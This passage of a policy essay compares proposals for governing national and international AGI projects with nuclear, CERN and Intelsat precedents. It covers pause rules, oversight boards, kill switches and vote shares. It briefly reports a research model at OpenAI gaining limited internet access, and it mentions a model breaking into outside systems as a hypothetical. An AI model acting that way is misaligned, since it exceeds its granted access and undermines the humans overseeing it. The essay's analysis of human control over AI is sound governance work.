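| Limits on automated research | The AEC licensed large reactors before testing their emergency cooling | Leaders may raise the limits when a rival gets closer |

The board is the most important of these. Congress would empower it to approve or forbid training larger models and using them inside the project. Hastings-Woodhouse borrows its membership rules from the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which has at most five members, all experts, with no more than three from one party. She wants members who understand catastrophic AI risks, since many machine learning researchers have never studied them. She cites as a warning the Interim Committee, which advised Truman on atomic energy in 1945. Four physicists advised the committee, but they were not full members, and other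 scientists who opposed using the bomb on Japan had to resort to a report and a petition.

Before each major step, such as starting a training run or connecting a model to new systems, the technical staff would have to present a safety case. The project could continue only if a supermajority of the board agreed. If the board lacked a quorum, the project would have to wait, whereas the weapons plants kept operating when the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board lost its quorum in 2025. A president in a hurry would therefore have a strong reason to fill the seats with supporters. The president might also be able to dismiss members who resisted, since the Supreme Court ended removal protections for agency officials in June 2026.

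The pause rules would let any member of the technical staff halt a training run immediately, as a worker on a Toyota assembly line can pull a cord to stop production. The employee might have to justify the halt in writing within an hour, and increasingly senior people would have to approve a longer pause. The president could also order a halt. Hastings-Woodhouse accepts that a saboteur could abuse the rule, but an unjustified pause would be short. Deciding when a longer pause should end is harder. She admits that nobody yet has a complete set of danger thresholds or tests that reliably detect them.

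For dissent, she recommends a procedure that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses. A three-person panel, ideally from outside the objector's chain of command, decides the technical dispute, and the objector can appeal. In her version, a representative could speak for the objector, who would stay anonymous, and contractors could use the procedure too. Such a procedure might have helped Thiokol's engineers before the *Challenger* launch if the panel could have met within hours. For emergencies, she suggests copying a government alert system created in 1959. In its first year, the time it took critical intelligence to reach the White House fell from nine and a half hours to less than one.

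The other features depend on people who don't want the project to hurry. A separate risk team would estimate the chance of catastrophe before each step, and a special inspector general could examine the project's safety practices. But presidents can remove inspectors general, and President Trump dismissed about 17 of them in January 2025. An intelligence office outside the project would have less reason to exaggerate China's progress than the people building AGI. But Hastings-Woodhouse suggests the office could belong to the Defense Department, in which case it might still exaggerate. She also wants the project to cap how much AI speeds up research, because if AI made research 30 times faster, people might need 30 times as many hours to check it.

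None of the seven features would compensate people harmed by the project, and most would inform officials rather than the public. Most also don't require public ownership. Congress could give a board binding authority over Anthropic and OpenAI, protect employees who dissent, and require both companies to present safety cases before training larger models.

Hastings-Woodhouse concludes that following her rules would delay AGI until researchers can show that much more powerful systems are safe, and she thinks the project should accept the delay. The commission that called for a new Manhattan Project wanted it to race to AGI. A government that nationalized AI for that reason would have to let its board stop the project, perhaps for years, while its intelligence officers reported that China was catching up.

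## What the comparison implies for an international AI project

A national AI project would make one government the owner, the main customer and the judge of safety. If several governments shared the project, they could check one another, but someone would still have to decide when a model was too dangerous to train or release. Governments considered sharing atomic energy in this way in 1946. Since then they have shared control of a nuclear inspectorate, a physics laboratory and a satellite network, with very different rules on who decides.

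### The Baruch Plan

In January 1946 Secretary of State James Byrnes set up a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson, to study international control of atomic energy. By March its consultants, who included Robert Oppenheimer and David Lilienthal, had written a plan. They thought a treaty banning atomic weapons would not work, even with inspectors to enforce it. Because the same plant can make reactor fuel or bomb material, inspectors would have had to guess each government's intentions.

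*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* proposed an Atomic Development Authority, under the United Nations, that would do all the "intrinsically dangerous" work itself. The Authority would own or lease the world's useful deposits of uranium and thorium, run the plants that made bomb material, and conduct all research on atomic explosives. Nations and companies could do safer work under license, including conducting most research and running some kinds of power reactor.

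Exclusive ownership would have made cheating easier to recognize. An inspector who found a secret enrichment plant would not need to know its purpose, because nobody except the Authority could lawfully run one. A government could still seize a plant on its own territory, and *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* conceded that UN guards could do little to stop it. The consultants wanted to spread plants and stockpiles among nations so that a seizure in one country would leave the others with similar facilities. They estimated that the country that seized a plant would need a year or more to make enough weapons to affect a war.

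The plan dealt with war much better than with accidents. It treated activities as dangerous if they were useful for making bombs, so governments would have kept many of the reactors that could melt down. The Authority would also have promoted atomic energy while controlling it, the same combination of duties that later damaged the AEC. Part of the plan rested on a technical mistake. According to *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), the plan's supporters believed they could "denature" nuclear fuel so that nobody could make a bomb from it, which is not really possible.

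Bernard Baruch, a financier, presented a revised version to the UN on June 14, 1946. In *The Baruch Plan* (1946) he demanded that violators be punished swiftly and that no country be able to use its Security Council veto to escape punishment. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only after the control system was working. Baruch also wanted an early survey of Soviet resources, which would have opened Soviet territory to outsiders while the Americans still had their bombs. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a "hidden U.S. veto," because the United States could have abandoned the plan partway through without losing much.

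Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. A telegram from Smith (1946), the American ambassador in Moscow, summarized Gromyko's plan as a ban on producing and using atomic weapons and the destruction of existing stocks. The United States would have had three months to destroy its bombs. The plan would have kept the veto and left punishment to each country's laws. In December, ten members of the UN Atomic Energy Commission voted for the American plan. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the plan could not work without Soviet cooperation.

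Zaidi and Dafoe consider the failure of the talks "overdetermined," since the American and Soviet governments distrusted each other and both came to use the talks for propaganda. Soviet documents in the University of Maryland's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* collection show that Stalin and his foreign minister, Molotov, followed the talks closely but did not necessarily think an agreement was possible or desirable. The quarrel over the veto probably mattered less than it seemed, because the only real sanction against a great power was the threat of war. It was harder to agree on the order of the steps, since each side wanted the other to give up its advantage first.

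An AI authority would have the same problem. The leading country would want to inspect its rivals before restricting its own models, and its rivals would want those restrictions in place before they allowed inspections. Spreading the facilities among nations would also offer less protection than the 1946 planners expected, because a country that seized a data center could use the model inside it in less than a year.

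### The International Atomic Energy Agency

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, has much weaker powers than the Authority would have had, and does not run the world's reactors or enrichment plants. Its inspectors check whether governments have diverted nuclear material from peaceful uses to weapons, mainly by comparing a country's records of its material with their own measurements. If the agency's board finds a violation, it can report the country to the Security Council, where the permanent members still have the veto that Baruch wanted to remove.

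A country with an unsafe reactor can pass IAEA safeguards inspections as long as it accounts for its uranium. The IAEA also publishes safety standards, but they bind only the agency's own operations and the projects it assists, unless a government writes them into national law. The Convention on Nuclear Safety, a 1994 treaty, requires its members to have a regulator and to let other members review their reports. It doesn't give the IAEA the authority to shut down any plant.

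After Chernobyl, the nuclear agency's advisers could explain the flaw in the control rods but could not close the other RBMK reactors. Lithuania shut its two at Ignalina, in 2004 and 2009, because the European Union had made closure a condition of membership. The European Union had more influence over the reactors than the agency did because Lithuania wanted to join.

### CERN's review of its own collider

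CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, belongs to its member governments, and each has one vote on its council. Before CERN started the Large Hadron Collider in 2008, some people feared that the collisions might create tiny black holes that would swallow the Earth. CERN asked a small group of physicists, mostly from its own staff, to assess the danger.

The group argued that similar collisions already happen in nature. Cosmic rays hit the Earth and other bodies with more energy than the collider could produce, and these bodies have survived. This argument had one gap, because a black hole made by a cosmic ray would fly through the Earth, whereas one made by two colliding beams might move slowly enough to stay. The physicists therefore looked at white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dense enough to stop even a fast black hole and have also survived. A panel of outside scientists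 who advised CERN endorsed the conclusion.

CERN's safety evidence for its collider was stronger than the wartime calculations about igniting the atmosphere, because it relied on observations of cosmic rays as well as theory. CERN also published it before starting the collider, whereas Los Alamos kept its report secret for decades. But most of the reviewers worked for CERN, which wanted to run the experiment. The separate risk team that Hastings-Woodhouse proposes would avoid this conflict of interest in an AI project, but it could not draw on similar observations, because frontier AI models do not occur in nature.

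Opponents of the collider also took legal action, but no court held a full trial on the physics. Two men sued in Hawaii because the US government had helped pay for the machine. A federal judge dismissed the case in 2008 for lack of jurisdiction, finding that the American contribution was too small for US environmental law to apply. An appeals court upheld the dismissal in 2010, partly because the United States did not control CERN. Germany's Constitutional Court rejected another complaint that year because the woman who brought it had not explained convincingly how the collider could cause a disaster. CERN's agreements with Switzerland and France, where the collider lies, give it immunity in their courts unless it waives that protection.

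### Intelsat

Intelsat, which built the first global network of communications satellites, is the closest precedent for a commercial AI project. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes how the United States, European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia founded it in 1964. Members invested in the system, paid to use it and shared the returns. A private American company, COMSAT, managed it and hired other companies to develop the technology.

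Votes depended on each country's use of the system, which the founders first estimated from international telephone traffic. The United States began with 60.1 percent of the vote and could never fall below 50.5 percent. For fourteen kinds of important decision it needed a further 12.5 percent, so at least one European country had to agree. If members were deadlocked for 60 days over certain matters, including budgets, contracts and launches, the extra requirement fell to 8.5 percent. Canada, Australia and Japan together held exactly that much, so the Europeans could only delay a launch that those three countries and the United States supported.

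Intelsat's founders agreed on these terms within two years, partly by making them temporary. The system achieved global coverage in 1969. In 1973, permanent rules capped the American vote at 40 percent, and COMSAT later lost its role as manager. Governments privatized Intelsat in 2001.

Intelsat shows that a country with a large technical lead will sometimes share control. The United States shared control of Intelsat because it wanted a propaganda victory over the Soviet Union and needed other countries to accept ground stations. But a failed satellite mostly cost the members money. They never had to vote on whether to expose millions of people to the risk of a catastrophe, and in practice they made most decisions unanimously.

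### Belfield's four institutions

Three of these precedents reappear in current proposals for AI. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, combines them with national regulation in four institutions:

- National regulators would supervise training runs above a certain amount of computing, at first about 10^26 calculations. They might eventually have to approve a run before it started and a model before its release.
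- An International AI Agency would write common standards, monitor whether companies and countries follow them, and help share the benefits of AI.
- A Secure Chips Agreement would deny the most advanced AI chips to countries that the agency had not found compliant.
- The United States, its allies and leading companies would jointly train frontier models in a public-private partnership.

Under this plan, national regulators could order companies to stop work, while the agency would set standards and carry out inspections. Belfield compares the agency's future rules to IAEA "safeguards," but he sometimes uses that word for checks on reactor safety as well as checks that nuclear material isn't diverted to weapons. The distinction matters for AI because an inspector might confirm that a data center was running only the training job its owner had declared, without knowing whether the resulting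 model would be safe.

The chip agreement would give the agency's findings more force than the IAEA's safety standards have. Only a few companies, all in the United States or friendly countries, can make the most advanced chips and the machines that produce them. Chips also become outdated quickly, so a country could not rely on a stockpile for long. The agreement might still encourage smuggling, or research into training models with less computing power.

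Belfield compares the joint project with a private one and a purely national one on seven qualities. He ranks the joint project first on five, including safety and resistance to misuse, but second on security and last on feasibility. He acknowledges that experts disagree on these questions. His safety ranking is hard to reconcile with how he expects the project to be run, with the US government making the final decisions after consulting allies who have no formal vote.

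The allies could still threaten to leave. The Netherlands makes essential chipmaking machines, and South Korea provides other parts of the supply chain. They would have the same kind of influence DuPont had at Hanford, but it would probably weaken once the project had its chips.

Belfield mentions a more dependable tool, though he presents it mainly as a defense against smuggling. Engineers could design chips that start a training run only after every party has approved it with a cryptographic signature. Each member could then veto the start of training, whatever the formal rules said. The technology still needs research, and a member could use its veto to win an unrelated argument.

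### MacAskill's "Intelsat for AGI"

The philosopher William MacAskill proposes giving allies more formal power in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). The nine founding members would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The first five already share intelligence closely, and the other four are important to making chips. Other countries and large companies could buy shares later, but only countries could vote.

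The project would hire one or more companies, such as Anthropic or OpenAI, to build AGI. Members would agree not to train a model using more than 10^27 calculations unless the project approved the training and could check that the model would not learn to automate AI research. The project could change this limit as algorithms improved. Non-member countries that obeyed the limit would receive some of the project's profits and access to some of its models, and members would cut off AI-related trade with countries that did not.

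MacAskill proposes two physical protections against an American takeover of the project. Half the computing power would be outside the United States, and leaders of all the founding countries would have access to kill switches in the data centers. The project would also encrypt the model's weights and divide them among the founders, so that at least six of the nine would have to agree to unlock them.

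The project could use Shamir's secret sharing to require at least six founders to cooperate before anyone can decrypt the model's weights. It would hide the decryption key as the value of a curve at zero and give each founder a different point on the curve. It would choose a type of curve that any six points determine, so five founders who pooled their points would still know nothing about the key. This protects stored weights better than weights in use, because a computer needs a decrypted copy to run the model, and a government that controlled the building might be able to take that copy.

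In the footnotes to Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, the newsletter version of his proposal, MacAskill admits that the United States might not accept the kill switches. He suggests that each founder could instead own part of the hardware and be able to destroy only its own chips. Allies could then slow the project, but the American half would keep running.

### Releasing a model and stopping its training

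MacAskill would give the United States 52 percent of the shares and the other eight founders 15 percent in total. He would reserve 10 percent for countries that obey the rules and offer the remaining 23 percent to later investors. Most decisions would need a simple majority of votes, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions, including when to deploy a model, would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders (six of nine).

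If each share carries a vote, the founders together can just reach the required 66.67 percent:

52 + 15 = 67

Suppose the eight smaller founders have equal shares of 1.875 percent each. If one objects, the other founders, including the United States, have 65.125 percent and need help from countries that joined later. If the United States has the support of only five other founders, the minimum required, they have about 61.4 percent together and need another 5.3 points. No release could happen without the United States, because all the other countries together have 48 percent. Any four of the smaller founders could also block a release by refusing to agree, though they would have 7.5 percent of the votes.

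The draft treaty attached to the proposal gives the allies much less protection, because it leaves out the requirement that six founders agree. Washington could then release a model against the wishes of all eight other founders if it found 14.7 points among later members. It might not even need those. Suppose that companies, which can't vote, bought the whole 23 percent, and the project counted only the shares that countries held. The American share of the vote would be

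52 ÷ 77 = 67.5 percent

which is more than two thirds. The treaty does not explain whether to count the votes this way.

Washington's allies could block the release of a dangerous model, but they could not stop the project from training it. The treaty's list of major decisions includes deploying a model and releasing its weights, but not starting, continuing or stopping a training run. Decisions about training would therefore be ordinary ones, which Washington could make alone. The allies might also be unable to stop the project from using the model internally, because the treaty does not define deployment. A model can cause trouble before anyone releases it, as when a research model at OpenAI gained limited internet access in September 2026.

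| Decision | Approval needed in the main proposal | Who could prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Release a model | Two thirds of votes and six of nine founders | The United States; any four founders; countries with more than a third of votes |
| Continue a training run | Simple majority, if anyone calls a vote | The United States, or possibly an ally with a kill switch |
| Stop a training run | Simple majority | The United States |
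| Enforce the project's agreements | Two thirds of votes and six of nine founders | The United States; any four founders; countries with more than a third of votes |

The allies could try to fix this in advance. The draft treaty requires the project to follow a responsible scaling policy approved by two thirds of the votes, and that policy could state when training must stop. But enforcing the project's agreements also counts as a major decision, so the United States could block enforcement against itself. This is close to the veto that Baruch rejected in 1946. The kill switches would be a last resort, but the draft treaty does not mention them or the divided weights. The main proposal does not specify whether one leader could use a switch alone.

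It would be safer to require a two-thirds vote to start or continue the most dangerous training runs. If too few members agreed, the work would stop by default, as it would under the board that Hastings-Woodhouse proposes for a national project. A government could abuse this rule to win trade concessions, but under the present rule, the country that most wants to continue also decides whether to stop.

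### Checks, speed and responsibility

The best argument for sharing control is that governments can restrain one another. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) considers what would happen if AGI quickly led to superintelligence and gave its developers an overwhelming advantage. The governing board of an international project might then become, in effect, a world government. If one member became authoritarian, the others could oppose it, whereas a national project would have no foreign members to object. The note recommends temporary rules, as at Intelsat, because nobody yet knows how to design such a government. Temporary rules would help only if the strongest member still needed the others when the rules were renegotiated.

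A joint project would also end competition among its members' companies, at least for the largest training runs, but it might not slow AI down overall. MacAskill wants the project to train models with perhaps three or ten times as much computing power as companies would otherwise use, so that it stays far ahead of its rivals. He accepts a large safety tradeoff: AGI would arrive sooner, but the project would have more control over its development, including the ability to pause. Under his voting rule, the country most likely to care about staying ahead would decide when to pause.

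Shared decisions take longer. A few extra weeks before a release could give more people time to find a fault, but a delay in stopping a model that is breaking into outside systems would be dangerous. Under OpenAI's monitoring rules, staff have 30 minutes to explain an alert, while Intelsat allowed 60 days for some disagreements. An AI project could let any founder order an immediate halt and then require a vote before work resumed, but neither MacAskill nor Belfield sets out such a rule.

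Sharing control can also make it hard to identify who accepted a risk. The company that trained a harmful model could blame the board that approved it, and each government could say it had relied on the others. Two Soviet ministries similarly divided responsibility for the RBMK reactor. Recording how each country voted and why would help later investigators, though members might keep those records secret for decades.

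MacAskill has become more hesitant about the idea since he first wrote the proposal. He now thinks it more likely that AI research done by AI will speed up progress only modestly, and that ordinary commercial incentives will lead companies to make AI do what people intend. Since he published the proposal in January 2026, OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra has supported his view of commercial incentives, but METR's November estimate of Anthropic's acceleration has cast some doubt on his view that the speedup will be modest.

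### Immunity of international bodies

People harmed by a joint project might have nobody to sue. Many international organizations are protected from lawsuits, usually by the treaties that create them, much as sovereign immunity protects national governments. In 2010 UN peacekeepers almost certainly brought cholera to Haiti, where it killed nearly 10,000 people. Victims sued in New York, but a federal appeals court ruled in 2016 that the UN was immune, even though the UN had given them no other way to have their claims heard.

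In 2019 the U.S. Supreme Court slightly reduced international organizations' legal protection by allowing some suits over their commercial activities, which might include selling access to an AI model. It added that an organization's founding treaty can give it stronger immunity. Victims could also try to sue the company that built the model, though the member governments would probably have to indemnify it, as in a national project.

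The founders could avoid this by accepting liability in the treaty. A 1972 convention on space accidents makes countries pay for damage their satellites cause on the ground, even if they weren't negligent. If several countries launch a satellite together, the victim's government can claim the full amount from any of them. Canada based its claim partly on the convention after a Soviet satellite with a nuclear reactor broke up over its territory in 1978, and the Soviet Union paid 3 million Canadian dollars. MacAskill's draft treaty promises other countries a share of the project's profits but has no rule for compensating them for accidents the project causes.

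### China and support for an AI agency

Neither of the joint projects would include China as a founder. Belfield thinks a joint US-China project is neither feasible nor desirable, because of the risk of espionage and AI's military uses. He also expects his inspection agency to begin without China. MacAskill would invite China to join later and leaves Taiwan out of the founding group partly to make that easier. But as a member, China would have to stop training its largest models independently, while the United States kept a majority of the votes. If China refused, it would lose AI-related trade with the members and have a strong reason to speed up its own program.

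An international project would therefore mostly reduce racing among friendly countries, just as merging American companies would mostly reduce racing among those companies. *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* finds no clear example of major powers restricting the development of a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute. Rivals have cooperated in more limited ways. In the 1990s, American nuclear laboratories worked with Chinese and Russian ones on protecting nuclear material, while avoiding exchanging weapon designs. AI developers could similarly share methods for containing a model without sharing the model itself.

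An inspection agency has attracted more support than a jointly owned project. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) reports that UN Secretary-General António Guterres proposed an AI equivalent of the IAEA, while OpenAI's Sam Altman suggested something closer to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. In 2026 Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, also invoked the IAEA. The Cairo Review reports that he suggested the United States could use its lead to build a global system that might include China. OpenAI could gain from common rules that also restrained its rivals, so its support does not show that it would accept an outside order to stop.

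The US government has been much less receptive. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected attempts by international bodies to control AI centrally. China had proposed a new world AI organization two months earlier, emphasizing cooperation and wider access to the technology. Frontier AI was on the agenda for the American and Chinese presidents' meeting in Beijing in May 2026, but The Cairo Review predicted major political obstacles to a real dialogue.

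An agency modeled on the IAEA could admit both countries without requiring either to hand over its models. It would also leave each government to decide whether its own companies should stop, unless the members gave it a power over safety that the IAEA has never had.
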